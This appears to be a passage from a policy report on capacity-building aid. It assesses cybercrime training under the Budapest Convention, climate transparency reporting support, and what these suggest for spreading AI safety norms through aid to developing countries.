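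Five of the original seven countries now help teach their neighbours. The Council of Europe's *Global Action on Cybercrime Enhanced (GLACY-e)* lists Mauritius, the Philippines, Senegal, Sri Lanka and Tonga among the project's eight regional hubs.

### How far the laws spread

The Programme Office also tracks cybercrime legislation around the world. The table draws on the Council of Europe's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013* (2026). The first two columns of figures show how many states had most of the treaty's provisions "largely in place" in January 2013 and in December 2025. A state has treaty links if it is a member of the treaty, has signed it or has been invited to join.

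| Region (number of states) | Criminal offences, 2013 to 2025 | Procedural powers, 2013 to 2025 | Had taken part in Council activities by 2025 | Had treaty links in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa (54) | 6 to 34 | 5 to 27 | 53 | 18 |
| Americas (35) | 10 to 24 | 5 to 19 | 35 | 18 |
| Asia (42) | 13 to 21 | 8 to 12 | 36 | 8 |
| Europe (48) | 38 to 46 | 31 to 37 | 48 | 46 |
| Oceania (14) | 3 to 9 | 1 to 9 | 14 | 7 |
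| World (193) | 70 to 134 | 50 to 104 | 186 | 97 |

The number of states with cybercrime offences in law rose by 64 worldwide, and Africa accounted for 28 of these, more than any other region. Results were most disappointing in Asia, where the number of states with procedural powers fell from 13 in 2018 to 11 in 2020 and was 12 in 2025. Of the region's 42 states, 36 had taken part in at least one capacity-building activity, so participation alone was evidently not enough.

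Treaty links may explain part of the difference. Only 19 percent of Asian states have them, compared with 33 percent in Africa and about half in the Americas and Oceania. Asia also has the smallest share of states with procedural powers. Perhaps the prospect of membership motivates governments to reform, as the triad is meant to do. But governments also have to reform to join, so causation could run the other way.

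At least 30 states have enacted the offences but not the matching powers. A parliament can quickly copy the treaty's definition of hacking, but a power to seize a company's data needs police who can handle the evidence and judges who know when to refuse a request. The Council reports that some governments wait to pass such laws until their authorities can apply them. This is the opposite of isomorphic mimicry, and it means a slow reform can be better than the table suggests. Other governments have left drafts pending for years, or passed an act and never issued the regulations it needs.

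All these figures describe the second step on the four-step scale of adoption, a law. They don't show whether police solve more cases or courts convict the right people. There is some evidence of practical work. In 2025, GLACY-e supported a task force in Asia that went through more than 33,000 images and videos of child abuse and prioritised cases involving 136 children and 70 suspects. To credit such results to training, one would need to know how many cases the same police forces handled before they were trained.

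### Did the training cause the new laws?

The Programme Office compiled the figures used to judge its own success. Its annual report for 2025 describes the 134 states as "direct legislative impact" of its work, but 70 of them, including 38 in Europe, already had the offences before the Office opened. It also describes the new laws as "in line with" the treaty, but a footnote in the legislation overview cautions that a state with provisions "largely in place" does not necessarily comply fully.

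The overview's own counts show only a small rise in the pace of reform after 2018, though it states that the pace "significantly increased". About 4.6 states a year put most of the offences in place between 2013 and 2018, and about 5.2 a year did so afterwards. The Council probably reported its counts honestly, since it also published unfavourable figures, including the falls in Asia and a drop from 39 to 37 in the number of European states with procedural powers. But the counts are probably rough, since the Council admits that it can be hard to tell whether a state has a given power without a closer look.

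A bigger problem is that there are too few untrained states to compare with the trained ones. By January 2013, 128 of 193 states had taken part in Council activities, and by 2025 the number had risen to 186, leaving only seven that had not.

Comparing heavily trained countries with lightly trained ones doesn't show what the training achieved, because the Office favours states that are already members or about to join. A Council of Europe sheet of project results for 2016 to 2024 lists 44 countries that had support with legislation and 29 with legislation largely in place. If the 29 are among the 44, that is 66 percent, compared with about 61 percent of all states outside Europe that had the criminal offences largely in place in 2025. The supported countries may have started further behind, but the sheet doesn't give their starting point.

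The timing suggests that other causes mattered, at least for membership. The number of states with treaty links rose only from 71 in January 2018 to 74 in February 2020, when GLACY+ was fully under way. It then rose to 97 by December 2025, with most of the growth after 2022. The Council itself gives two other reasons. In May 2022 it opened a protocol that would give members faster access to electronic evidence held abroad, and between 2022 and 2024 governments negotiated a new UN treaty on cybercrime. The negotiators worked closely with the Budapest text, so many governments became more familiar with it.

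The Council still has a reasonable case, since it reports that the accessions of 2024 and 2025 all followed support from the Office, mainly with new legislation. A new treaty can interest a justice minister, but someone still has to draft the bill. CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026) records that the country became the 82nd member in May 2026.

The treaty's text may also have had its own influence. By the Council's count, 164 states have used it as a guideline or source for their laws, but 124 had already done so by 2013. At least 37 of the states that now have most of the offences in place have no treaty links. African governments also had another prompt, the convention on cybersecurity and data protection that the African Union adopted in 2014. Most likely, training sped up reform and improved the drafting in countries whose governments already wanted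 a law. There is much less evidence that training made governments want one.

Researchers could check this without a new programme. The Office publishes an inventory of its activities since 2014, and 65 states had not taken part in any activity by January 2013. Independent lawyers could date each later reform in those states and see whether laws tended to change soon after the first visit, whatever the year. They would also need to record who asked for the visit. The audits the Council cites covered risk management, internal controls and its contracts with donors, so they don't answer the question.

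### Cybercrime laws and journalists

In June 2020, a Manila court convicted the journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize the following year, and a former colleague of "cyber libel" under the Philippines' Cybercrime Prevention Act. Their news site had published the article in May 2012, months before the act became law, but prosecutors argued that correcting a typing error in 2014 amounted to publishing it again.

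The Philippines was one of GLACY's seven priority countries. The June 2016 courses were meant for, among others, the cybercrime division of the National Bureau of Investigation, the agency that arrested Ressa in 2019. There is no sign that the trainers encouraged such a case, and the act predated the project, but it already contained the libel clause when the donors were training people to enforce it.

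Nigeria and Tunisia are harder for the Council to explain, because both joined the treaty after the problems with their laws were public. In March 2022, West Africa's regional court ruled that the "cyberstalking" section of Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act violated freedom of expression. Nigeria joined the treaty that July. It narrowed the section in 2024, but police detained the investigative journalist Daniel Ojukwu under the act a few months later. Tunisia issued a decree in September 2022 that punishes "false news" online with up to five years in prison, and joined the treaty in early 2024. That May, a court sentenced the broadcasters Mourad Zeghidi and Borhen Bsaies to a year each in prison over their comments.

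Defenders of the programmes reply that the treaty contains no offence of libel or false news. National lawmakers added those clauses. The treaty requires protection for human rights whenever police use its procedural powers. According to the Cybil Portal, GLACY+ had the stated aim of "ensuring compliance with international human rights standards". The Office has also supported data protection reforms in Fiji and Mozambique and offered training to defence lawyers in Moldova. Without any of this, governments could still have passed repressive laws, and the police would have known less about the limits on their powers.

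The reply is fair as a description of the treaty's text, but the safeguards written there didn't stop Nigeria or Tunisia from joining. The Council's count also misses the problem, because a state qualifies as having the offences "largely in place" if its law contains most of those in the treaty, whatever else the law contains. A parliament that adds a vague clause on false news therefore counts as the same success as one that doesn't. An officer trained in digital forensics can likewise use the training to trace a fraudster or a newspaper's source.

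The new UN treaty may make such cases harder to raise. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that governments are still arguing over what part civil society groups may play in the treaty's meetings. Some proposals would restrict references to particular countries' situations. Under such a rule, a press freedom group could speak about journalists in general but might not be able to mention Tunisia.

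### Oxford's maturity reviews

Counting laws measures only a small part of cybersecurity. The University of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre uses a broader measure, the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations, which first appeared in 2014. It has five dimensions: policy and strategy, culture and society, knowledge and skills, law and regulation, and standards and technology. Reviewers spend several days in a country questioning groups of officials, companies, academics and others. They place the country at one of five stages on each topic, from "start-up", where little or nothing exists, to "dynamic", where institutions adapt quickly as threats change.

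Like UNESCO's AI readiness assessment, an Oxford review relies heavily on what local participants tell the assessors. Its advantage is a fixed scale, so a second review can show whether a country's capacity has changed. The Organization of American States and the Inter-American Development Bank used the Oxford model across Latin America and the Caribbean in 2016 and again in 2020.

Barmpaliou and Pawlak (2025), in *Between Ambition and Pragmatism*, note that development banks often use donors' grants to pay for maturity assessments in support of their loans. A government may therefore have a reason to admit weaknesses when seeking a loan and to report progress afterwards, and comparisons of its assessments over time should allow for this.

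*Cybersecurity capacity-building: cross-national benefits and international divides* (2021), by Sadie Creese, William Dutton and colleagues, draws on reviews and other evidence from 73 countries, most of them at a low stage of cybersecurity maturity. More mature countries tended to have better outcomes, even after the researchers took account of other national differences. This is encouraging for investment in cybersecurity, but it concerns capacity rather than aid. A country can become more mature by spending its own money, or fail to do so despite many foreign projects.

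### Whose norms, and whose projects?

Governments at the UN have agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. *Unpacking Cyber Capacity Building Needs* (2023), published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), treats capacity-building as support for carrying out these norms. One norm is that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for cyberattacks. A government with no team to monitor its networks may sincerely accept that norm and still not know that an attack is under way from its territory.

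Homburger (2019), in *The Necessity and Pitfall of Cybersecurity Capacity Building for Norm Development*, accepts that capacity-building is necessary for this reason but warns that donors can also use it to promote their own interests. If rival donors teach different versions of a norm, international agreement may shrink. Bimantara (2022), in *The Normative Enactment of International Cybersecurity Capacity Building Assistance*, makes a similar argument about Japan and South Korea, whose aid differs because each has its own view of what the norms should be.

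Urbanovics (2026), in *Cyber Capacity-Building as a Geopolitical Tool*, looked for such differences in 1,026 projects from the Cybil Portal. UN bodies worked across the widest range of regions, the United States concentrated on strategically important ones, and the EU was most active in its own neighbourhood. Urbanovics also cites the researcher Robert Collett's finding that cyber projects have become more closely tied to foreign policy, regulation and the making of international norms. However, Urbanovics did not try to measure effectiveness, and data on where donors work and with whom can't show that a recipient changed its views. The portal also depends on organisations choosing to list their projects.

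The split over cybercrime that Homburger feared has been milder than it might have been. Russia first pushed for the UN treaty, but the Council of Europe reports that most of the final provisions came from the Budapest Convention and two older UN treaties. The Office had paid for experts from member and invited states to attend every negotiating session, so training money helped to shape the rival text. The contest isn't over. Propp (2026) reports in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* that 96 countries have signed the UN treaty but only three of the necessary 40 have ratified it. Governments will meet in January to consider negotiating a protocol, which Propp sees as another opening for Russia.

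Donors who broadly agree on norms still coordinate poorly. Barmpaliou and Pawlak describe separate communities for international security, criminal justice and technology, which run their own projects and do little to share knowledge systematically. In Southeast Asia, Japan set up a cybersecurity training centre in Bangkok in 2018, Singapore opened another for the same region in 2019, and South Korea started a third training scheme for the region's experts in 2023. The three schemes may have different strengths, but the same small group of qualified officials has to find time for all of them.

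The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, a coordination body founded in 2015, has more than 200 members and partners. It runs the Cybil Portal and matches countries that want help with organisations that can provide it. Yet HCSS (2021), a think tank in The Hague, still listed poor integration between cybersecurity and traditional development work among the main obstacles, and Barmpaliou and Pawlak still complained of fragmentation in 2025. They also found that most of the non-governmental organisations leading projects were Western, and saw no consistent effort to prepare local ones to take over.

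### What carries over to AI

The GLACY projects suggest that a small AI programme could work if it lasted long enough. An AI testing course could train a few people in each country to teach it, as in Mauritius, and the more advanced countries could then serve as regional hubs. A permanent office with its own lawyers and engineers would also retain more of what it learned than a series of consultants, but it would need steady income. The United States paused its funding for the Bucharest Office for six weeks in early 2025, and the project that helps pay for the treaty committee's meetings has no secure funding beyond 2026.

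The Budapest Convention is the hard part of cybersecurity capacity-building to copy for AI safety. A police force joins the Budapest system because it needs evidence from abroad, and every new member makes the system more useful to the others. AI safety offers much less of this mutual benefit. A health ministry that tests its chatbot protects its own patients, and the test works just as well if no other country runs one. Donors also have less of a selfish reason to help. Hohmann, Pirang and Benner (2017) point out in *Advancing Cybersecurity Capacity Building* that weak cybersecurity in one country harms others, but a chatbot that gives bad advice in Kiswahili does hardly any harm in donor countries. The incentive is stronger for dangers that cross borders, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or the loss of control of an advanced system, but most current AI programmes barely cover those.

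The Council of Europe has suggested that its cybercrime work could guide efforts to promote its newer treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. That treaty gives governments principles to apply, but it has no contact network like the one that lets Tonga call Germany about cybercrime. Its supporters could try to create one. If Kenya found that a widely used model was giving dangerous medical advice in Kiswahili, for example, the network could alert Tanzania and Uganda the same day and put all three in touch with the developer. Members could also share their test questions and results. Like the cybercrime network, this one would become more valuable as more countries joined, and small states with few engineers would gain the most.

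AI programmes should also expect laws to be misused. Disinformation is among the AI risks that African governments mention most, and a law against AI-generated falsehoods could easily be misused in the same way as false-news clauses. Donors who help to draft such a law should read the whole bill, including the parts they didn't write, and should check whom the police arrest under it before counting it as a success.

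## What did climate capacity-building achieve?

The effects of climate aid are easier to test than those of cybercrime aid because almost every developing country had to file the same report. The Paris Agreement set 31 December 2024 as the deadline for a first "biennial transparency report" on emissions and climate policy. About 60 percent of developing countries had filed one by June 2026. Countries that received help building a reporting system filed at a higher rate than the rest, but foreign consultants did much of the technical work. Evaluators found that similar grants did more to produce reports than to change policy.

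### Why the treaties pair duties with help

The 1992 UN climate convention required its members to report their emissions and the richer ones to pay the agreed full cost of developing countries' reports. The 2015 Paris Agreement kept this arrangement and called for more detailed reports. Article 13 of the agreement also promises developing countries continuous support for building their capacity to report, as the UN climate secretariat explains in *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026).

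*3 Reasons Why Capacity Building Is Critical for Implementing the Paris Agreement*, from the American research institute WRI, argues that if an agreement depends on every country taking part, every country must be able to. Governments choose their own targets under the Paris Agreement, and other governments can tell whether a country is meeting its target only if someone in that country counts the emissions.

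Greenhouse gas emissions are hard to count. To estimate the methane from beef cattle, for example, an official multiplies the number of animals by an emission factor. A million cattle at a standard factor of 31 kilograms each per year gives an estimate of 31,000 tonnes. But the official needs a recent cattle count from another ministry, and the standard factor may not suit local breeds or feed. The team must also estimate emissions for power stations, rubbish dumps and forests, and enter all the results in common tables.

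Countries must report an emissions inventory and their progress towards their national target. Reporting on adaptation (coping with the effects of climate change) is optional. Developing countries may use simpler methods or cover fewer years if they identify and justify each exception. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Commonwealth Countries' First Biennial Transparency Reports Review* (2026) found that 13 of the 23 Commonwealth countries that filed on time used this flexibility. Brunei, for instance, started its figures in 2010 instead of 1990. The least developed countries and small island states may also choose when to file.

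A government that files no climate reports pays no fine, but it may find it harder to raise money. The Commonwealth Secretariat points out that climate funds look for working national systems and good data before they approve large investments. Finance ministers therefore have a reason to pay attention to reporting even if they have no interest in emissions.

### Training for a carbon market

The Clean Development Mechanism, created by the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, let richer countries meet part of their emissions targets by buying credits from projects in developing ones. A wind farm in India could earn credits for the coal it replaced, and a European power company could buy them. The host country first had to set up an office to approve projects. Donors trained the staff of these offices and taught local firms to prepare the paperwork. In 2001, governments made the mechanism one of 15 priority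 areas for climate capacity-building, and in 2006 several UN agencies began a joint effort to bring more projects to Africa.

The help came from many donors without a common budget, so its total cost is hard to establish. Its results were uneven at best. China and India hosted most of the projects and Africa only a few percent, although many African governments had opened the required office. Those governments had reached the second step on the four-step scale of adoption (an institution), but their offices had little to do.

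This doesn't prove that the training was bad, because buyers wanted cheap credits in large quantities and would have gone to countries with big factories and coal plants however well donors had trained officials in Malawi. After 2012 the price of credits collapsed, and the skills lost most of their use. GEF's *Report of the Global Environment Facility to the Conference of the Parties* (2025) does not list the Clean Development Mechanism among the priority areas that the fund's latest capacity-building projects addressed.

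### The Capacity-building Initiative for Transparency

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which finances environmental work in developing countries under several treaties, offers governments up to $600,000 to prepare each climate transparency report. Its Capacity-building Initiative for Transparency (CBIT), which began in 2016, pays for the system behind the reports, such as databases, training and agreements between ministries to share figures.

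By June 2025, CBIT had committed $188 million to 104 projects in 98 countries, or about $1.8 million per project. Thirty-two of the projects were complete. The $188 million is around 6 percent of the $3 billion target for the UN's proposed Global Fund for AI. GEF (2025) reports that CBIT's allocation rose from $55 million to $75 million between its last two funding periods, and that the allocation for the reports themselves rose from $110 million to $145 million.

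The GEF Independent Evaluation Office evaluated the grants that the GEF gives countries to prepare reports under five environmental treaties, including the climate convention. It examined more than 500 projects and over 100 umbrella projects, using surveys, interviews and case studies in Jamaica, Madagascar and Thailand. The grants helped countries meet their reporting duties but had less success in influencing long-term policy, partly because the GEF did not consistently link them to its larger investments. Grants worked better when governments made them part of their own policy process, and some projects that had started badly recovered this way.

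Climate reports are meant to inform other governments, and they can do that even if ministers at home never read them, so it is too harsh to call the reporting isomorphic mimicry. The weak effect on policy is more worrying for AI, where donors mostly hope to change what agencies do.

### The Green Climate Fund's Readiness programme

The Green Climate Fund (GCF), the largest fund set up under the climate convention, started its Readiness programme in 2014 to help countries apply for its money. Until the Fund adopted a new strategy for 2024 to 2027, a government could request up to $1 million a year, plus up to $3 million for adaptation planning. The grants support the national office that deals with the Fund and local organisations that want to receive its money directly. The GCF Independent Evaluation Unit's *Independent Evaluation of the GCF's Readiness and Preparatory Support Programme*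 (2023) lists the programme's five objectives: coordinating climate finance, writing strategies, planning for adaptation, preparing projects and sharing knowledge.

Readiness therefore resembles a donor paying a ministry to fill in the donor's own application forms. This can still be useful, since a country that learns to prepare a sound project for one fund can take it to another. But success is hard to define, because a country may become very good at dealing with the Green Climate Fund without getting better at protecting its coast.

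The Fund's independent evaluators reviewed the programme in 2018 and 2023. In a summary of the second review, the GCF Independent Evaluation Unit (2023) called Readiness the Fund's key programme for meeting developing countries' climate finance needs, but expressed a reservation about its "value proposition". The evaluators designed the study to help the people running the programme make decisions, rather than to measure what would have happened without the grants.

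In March 2025, eleven years after the launch, the Fund published an assessment of outcomes and longer-term impact. This time its own Secretariat led the work, according to the Green Climate Fund's *Evaluation of the outcomes and impact-level results* (2025). A secretariat has better access to files than outside evaluators do, but it also has a stronger interest in a good result.

### Who filed, and did aid help?

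Of the 195 parties to the Paris Agreement, 88 met the December 2024 deadline for their first Biennial Transparency Reports. Nearly all of those that missed it were developing countries. In *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC*, Pingault and Martius (2025) counted 90 reports still missing at the end of February 2025, all from countries they classed as developing.

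Further transparency reports from developing countries arrived slowly. Sustainability Online's *90 parties to the Paris Agreement have submitted Biennial Transparency Reports* gave an early count of 57 developing countries that had submitted one. Global Issues' *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability at SB62* (2025) gave 67 for June 2025, and the UN climate secretariat counted 91 a year later. The number of least developed countries and small island states among them rose from 13 to 15 and then to 27.

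Paying for the reports was clearly not enough to get them all filed. By May 2025, the GEF had funded reports in 111 countries (GEF 2025). At least 44 of those countries had not filed by then, even if every developing country that had filed was among the 111. A year later, at least 20 still had not filed.

Help with the underlying system has a better record. In a presentation of its plans, the GEF states that nearly 70 percent of the 105 countries with CBIT support have filed a first report. It gives no rate for developing countries without that support, but the secretariat's June 2026 count of 91 filers allows a rough estimate. If 73 of the filers had CBIT support, the other 18 came from the 47 developing countries without it, a rate of about 38 percent.

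| Countries | With CBIT support | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| All developing countries | 73 of 105 (70%) | 18 of 47 (38%) |
| Least developed countries and small islands | 24–27 of 56 (43–48%) | 0–3 of about 20 (15% at most) |
| Other developing countries | 46–49 of 49 (94–100%) | 15–18 of about 27 (56–67%) |

The ranges in the lower rows follow from the totals. Only 27 least developed countries and small islands had filed, so at most 27 of the 73 filers CBIT supports belong to that group. At least 24 must, because CBIT supports just 49 countries outside the group.

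A gap as large as the one in the top row would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The gap also persists within both groups, so CBIT's better record isn't simply due to helping richer countries. The figures are approximate, because the GEF's percentage has no date and may not match the June count. If five more unsupported countries had filed by then, the rate for unsupported countries would rise from 38 to 49 percent, still well below 70.

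But CBIT goes to governments that ask for it, and a government that can organise a grant application is also more likely to finish a report, so some recipients might have filed just as soon without it. CBIT is also credited here for unfinished projects, since fewer than a third were complete in June 2025.

The GEF could test CBIT's effect using its existing records of when each country applied, received its grant and submitted its report. If countries that waited two years for their grant reported later than similar countries that waited six months, CBIT probably made a difference. Comparing only countries that had applied would remove part of the selection problem.

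Delays were common. More than 20 governments complained to the UN about the GEF and the agencies that manage its grants, including about slow and complicated access to funds. The Commonwealth Secretariat also attributes missed reporting deadlines to late applications by countries, slow recruitment of national coordinators and lack of experience with earlier climate reports. Its evidence is thin because only Mauritius and Grenada answered its survey.

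### Did foreign consultants write the reports?

Critics have long complained that climate capacity-building consists of brief visits by outsiders. The Coalition on Paris Agreement Capacity Building objects to short workshops in which foreign experts often play a large part. In *The Paris Framework for Climate Change Capacity Building* (2018), Khan, Roberts and colleagues proposed lasting national systems to replace what they saw as a decade of one-off, uncoordinated projects.

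Governments' own accounts largely support the complaint. In the UN climate secretariat's synthesis, more than 20 countries reported relying heavily on international consultants to compile inventories, model future emissions and help track progress towards national targets. Many also relied on the UN agency or other body handling their grant to help manage the process.

This doesn't show that foreigners wrote most of the reports. "More than 20" out of 91 could mean 21 or 80, and a consultant who models future emissions may not have worked on the policy chapter. Governments also have a reason to stress their weaknesses, because they use the same reports to ask for more support. On the positive side, many developing countries said that preparing the report had improved their understanding of the rules and tools. Many also said the reporting system had improved coordination between ministries.

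The worry about losing skills is better founded. Many governments depend on a handful of trained people in one climate office, and between 6 and 20 mentioned a shortage of permanent staff for the work. The Consultative Group of Experts, a separate UN body, reviewed the latest reports from 157 developing countries in *Problems, constraints, lessons learned and capacity-building needs* (2026). Among problems that affect the whole reporting process, countries most often mentioned weak institutional capacity to sustain and improve it. Some said their arrangements had no permanent mandate or team and depended on donors' projects.

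The way donors pay makes this worse. A single GEF application can cover two transparency reports, but the money still comes project by project. If there is a gap before the next grant, specialists on temporary contracts may find other jobs, and their replacements must learn the software. Governments have asked the GEF for a simpler, continuous process so they can keep their technical teams between reports.

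Donors have known about the lack of coordination for some time. The Paris Committee on Capacity-building's *Coherence and coordination of capacity-building activities of constituted bodies* (2019) dealt with how the climate bodies' programmes fit together. In 2026, governments still described several channels of support, each with its own procedures and timetable.

### Permanent teams and repeat reports

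A few countries seem to have avoided this cycle. Mauritius prepared its report in five months, which the Commonwealth Secretariat attributes to strong institutional planning. Guyana was the second country to file, in April 2024, more than eight months early. Both governments evidently had people who could do the work, but it is unclear from these cases how many of them hold permanent posts or who pays them.

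Colombia provides the best recent evidence of repeat reporting. It filed its second report on 8 August 2026, before any other country and almost five months ahead of the deadline. According to UN Climate Change's *Colombia becomes first country to submit its second Biennial Transparency Report* (2026), the report used better methods than the first and a stronger approach to tracking progress. One would expect this if the knowledge had stayed in the country. But Colombia is a middle-income country with strong universities, so it's a poor guide to what Tuvalu can manage.

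The remaining second reports are due by 31 December 2026. They will be a better test than the first round, because almost any country can produce one report with grants and consultants. But even a second report won't be conclusive, because a country can keep filing reports for years while receiving outside funding. Since it began, the GEF has approved funding for 564 reports of an older type, called national communications, in 151 countries, or nearly four per country.

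A second report that cost the donor less, or that the same national staff prepared with fewer consultants, would be better evidence. The GEF could ask in every grant application who worked on the last report, who employed them and where they are now. This would cost very little and would replace general statements about turnover with a retention rate.

Feedback has been slow as well. Outside experts are supposed to review each report so that the country can improve the next one. By the end of May 2026, 91 developing countries had filed reports, but the experts had published reviews for only 17 of them. The Commonwealth Secretariat blames a lack of money and trained reviewers. In May it supported a trial in Kigali in which reviewers handled reports from several of Africa's least developed countries together. It says this saved money and helped the countries learn from one another. But most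 governments have had to start their second report without expert feedback on their first.

### Emissions before adaptation?

Small island states have reason to complain about the reporting system. The compulsory part of the report covers emissions, but the small island states in the Commonwealth together produce less than 1 percent of the world's total. Reporting on rising seas and stronger storms, which threaten some of these countries' existence, is optional. One group of governments told the UN that the reporting tools were designed mainly for larger or higher-emitting countries.

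CBIT's projects follow the same order of priorities. The percentages below are shares of projects that include each kind of work, not of funding.

| Subject | Technical skills | Institutional arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions inventory | 90% | 74% |
| Tracking emissions cuts | 93% | 81% |
| Tracking adaptation | 68% | 58% |
| Tracking support | 52% | 33% |

Donors have an interest in putting emissions measurement before adaptation. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in India warms Germany as much as a tonne emitted in Germany, so German taxpayers benefit from knowing how much India emits. They benefit less from a sea wall in Kiribati, which mostly helps people who live there.

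The recipients' reports, however, do not show that they put adaptation first. Of the 157 developing countries in the expert group's review, 95 percent cited problems with emissions inventories and 88 percent cited problems with reporting on adaptation. Even among the least developed countries and small islands, inventories accounted for the largest share of the problems. CBIT can reasonably argue that it is helping where countries say they need help.

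One weakness in that reply is that the countries were describing problems with preparing reports, and the rules already specified what those reports must contain. A ministry will struggle most with the section it can't leave out. If adaptation were compulsory and inventories optional, their ranking might well be reversed. The figures are therefore weak evidence of whether a government would rather have a methane estimate or a flood warning system.

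Donors also pay for adaptation through other programmes. Adaptation planning is one of the five aims of Readiness. In the year to June 2025, the GEF supported 23 capacity-building projects on cutting emissions, 17 on adaptation, two on both and ten under CBIT. The GEF reports that 74 percent of its commitments in the current funding period relate directly or indirectly to adaptation, but this is a loose measure because it includes projects in which adaptation is only one significant objective among several.

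On balance, donors favoured emissions over adaptation when they helped with reporting, but they were mostly following rules that developing countries had also agreed to. It is much harder to argue that donors neglected adaptation altogether.

### What carries over to AI

Climate donors could rely on a treaty duty to report, a common reporting format and the prospect of finance. AI programmes have little of this. UNESCO's readiness assessment is somewhat like a transparency report, but no government has to complete one every two years. The nearest equivalent to the climate reporting duty is in the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which requires members to report within two years of joining and periodically after that. Few developing countries are likely to join soon, but donors could offer a trained reporting team to those that do, much as the cybercrime office in Bucharest helps new members.

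A common format would be harder to agree on for AI safety than for climate, because AI safety has no unit like the tonne of emissions. A first report could stick to things an official can count: the AI systems each ministry uses, those tested before launch, the failures reported, and the systems the government changed or withdrew as a result. The last count would measure changed conduct, the fourth step on the scale. Small states could leave some sections out if they said which ones and why, as Brunei did with its emissions figures.

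If the proposed Global Fund required such a report before making a large grant, most applicants would produce one, and many would hire a consultant to write it. Donors could reduce this reliance on consultants by paying officials' salaries instead of funding reports. The $600,000 that the GEF offers for one climate report would pay five officials $30,000 a year for four years, long enough to complete two reports. The government could take over one salary each year, so that most of the team would be on its payroll by the end of the grant.

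Whoever designs the form will have to decide which AI risks countries must report on. Donors gain most from information about dangers that cross borders, whereas recipients may care more about a welfare system that wrongly cuts off payments. The climate reports suggest that whichever subject is optional will get fewer projects and weaker institutions, and that a few years later the countries' own lists of needs will appear to justify the choice.

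## Should AI safety norms be spread through aid?

Donors help poor countries count their emissions partly because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Some supporters of AI safety aid argue similarly that dangerous AI can cross borders, so donors protect themselves by helping other governments control it. Critics reply that exported rules deepen dependence or slow development, or that donors should instead deal with the companies building the most powerful systems. The two sides often have different risks in mind, so both can be right.

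### Does weak oversight anywhere expose everyone?

Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, young campaigners from Encode, an AI advocacy group with members in countries such as Ghana, India and Kenya, argued that rich governments should help set up AI safety institutes in the global South for their own protection. Their paper, *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* (Podar, Baffour and colleagues, 2025), compares global regulation to a bucket that a single hole can empty, because companies could move risky work to countries with weak rules.

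Economists call this a weakest-link problem. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) gives disease control as an example, because an outbreak in one country can spread to all the others. It contrasts weakest-link problems with "best-shot" problems, where one breakthrough can help everyone. A mathematical method for proving that an AI system will behave as intended would be such a breakthrough, but training officials in many ministries would do little to produce it.

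How well the weakest-link argument works therefore depends on the risk:

| Risk | Where it can start | Does weak oversight in an aid-receiving country expose others? |
|---|---|---|
| Online fraud and faked audio or video | Almost anywhere with an internet connection | Yes |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Anywhere with access to a capable model | Yes |
| A welfare system that wrongly cuts off payments | The country that uses it | Hardly at all |
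| Training a dangerous frontier model | The few places with enough chips, power and money | Rarely, for now |

The last row matters most to people who worry about losing control of advanced AI. According to *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from the Fudan University centre that also trains foreign officials, the United States received $285.9 billion of the $344.7 billion in private AI investment worldwide in 2025. It has over 4,400 data centres, compared with about 260 in the whole of Africa. A developer trying to escape regulation could not easily train a frontier model in Malawi. The Gulf states would be a likelier refuge because they have capital and energy, but they don't need aid.

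Podar and colleagues' own examples also do little to show that aid protects the donor. In 2008, infant formula contaminated with melamine harmed the health of more than 300,000 children, and 24 countries imposed bans. But the regulator that failed was in China, where the formula was made. For frontier AI, the equivalent would be a regulatory failure in Washington or Beijing. Their other example is the toxic waste that rich countries shipped to poorer ones in the 1980s and 1990s. Most of the victims lived in the importing countries, which is a good reason to help those countries but has little to do with protecting the donor.

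Self-protection is a much better argument for aid against fraud and cyberattacks. A gang can download an open model, strip out its safeguards and target pensioners on another continent. The country where it operates needs investigators, a cybersecurity team and a way to report incidents to stop it. A national AI strategy would add little. Donors acting on this argument would also have to choose recipients by where the gangs operate, which may not be where the need for help with AI is greatest.

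### The complaint about dependence

Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, object that people in rich countries decide what AI is for and which safeguards it has, while people everywhere live with the results. They cite a 2020 count of 214 initiatives on AI ethics, governance and social good, 58 percent of them from Europe and North America. They argue that the main AI risks in the global South have less to do with system failures than with old patterns of extraction and exclusion. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, call the result a form of technological colonialism.

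Labour conditions are the most awkward example for supporters of AI safety. Contract workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines sort and label the material AI systems learn from. Some spend their days on descriptions or images of murder, rape and child abuse, often with little or no counselling. Companies use these labels to teach their systems what to block, so users in California are safer partly because of work that harms people in Nairobi. A course on responsible AI for Kenyan officials could easily leave out these harms.

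Critics also object to the terms on which governments get AI. A contract with a foreign supplier may give away a country's data and be expensive to leave. A citizen harmed by the product may find that the company's local office handles sales, while the people responsible for trustworthy AI are at headquarters, often in the United States.

Even choosing a technical setting can involve a value judgement. A model that screens patients for tuberculosis can be tuned to miss fewer cases or to raise fewer false alarms. The better choice depends partly on whether the clinic can afford follow-up tests, which a developer abroad may not know.

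The African Union's continental strategy is a useful test of whether local adaptation can answer these complaints. Okolo and Raji note that it shares some language with the EU's AI Act but sorts risks differently. The EU ranks uses of AI by how dangerous they are, from minimal to unacceptable. The African Union groups risks by the kind of harm:

- **Environmental:** electronic waste, carbon emissions and pressure on water supplies.
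- **System-level:** bias, discrimination and failures of data protection.
- **Structural:** unemployment, gender inequality, intellectual property and unequal access to AI. This is a different use of the word from the one in AI safety, where structural risks include the loss of human oversight.
- **African values:** misinformation, damage to human rights and democracy, and the erosion of native knowledge and culture.

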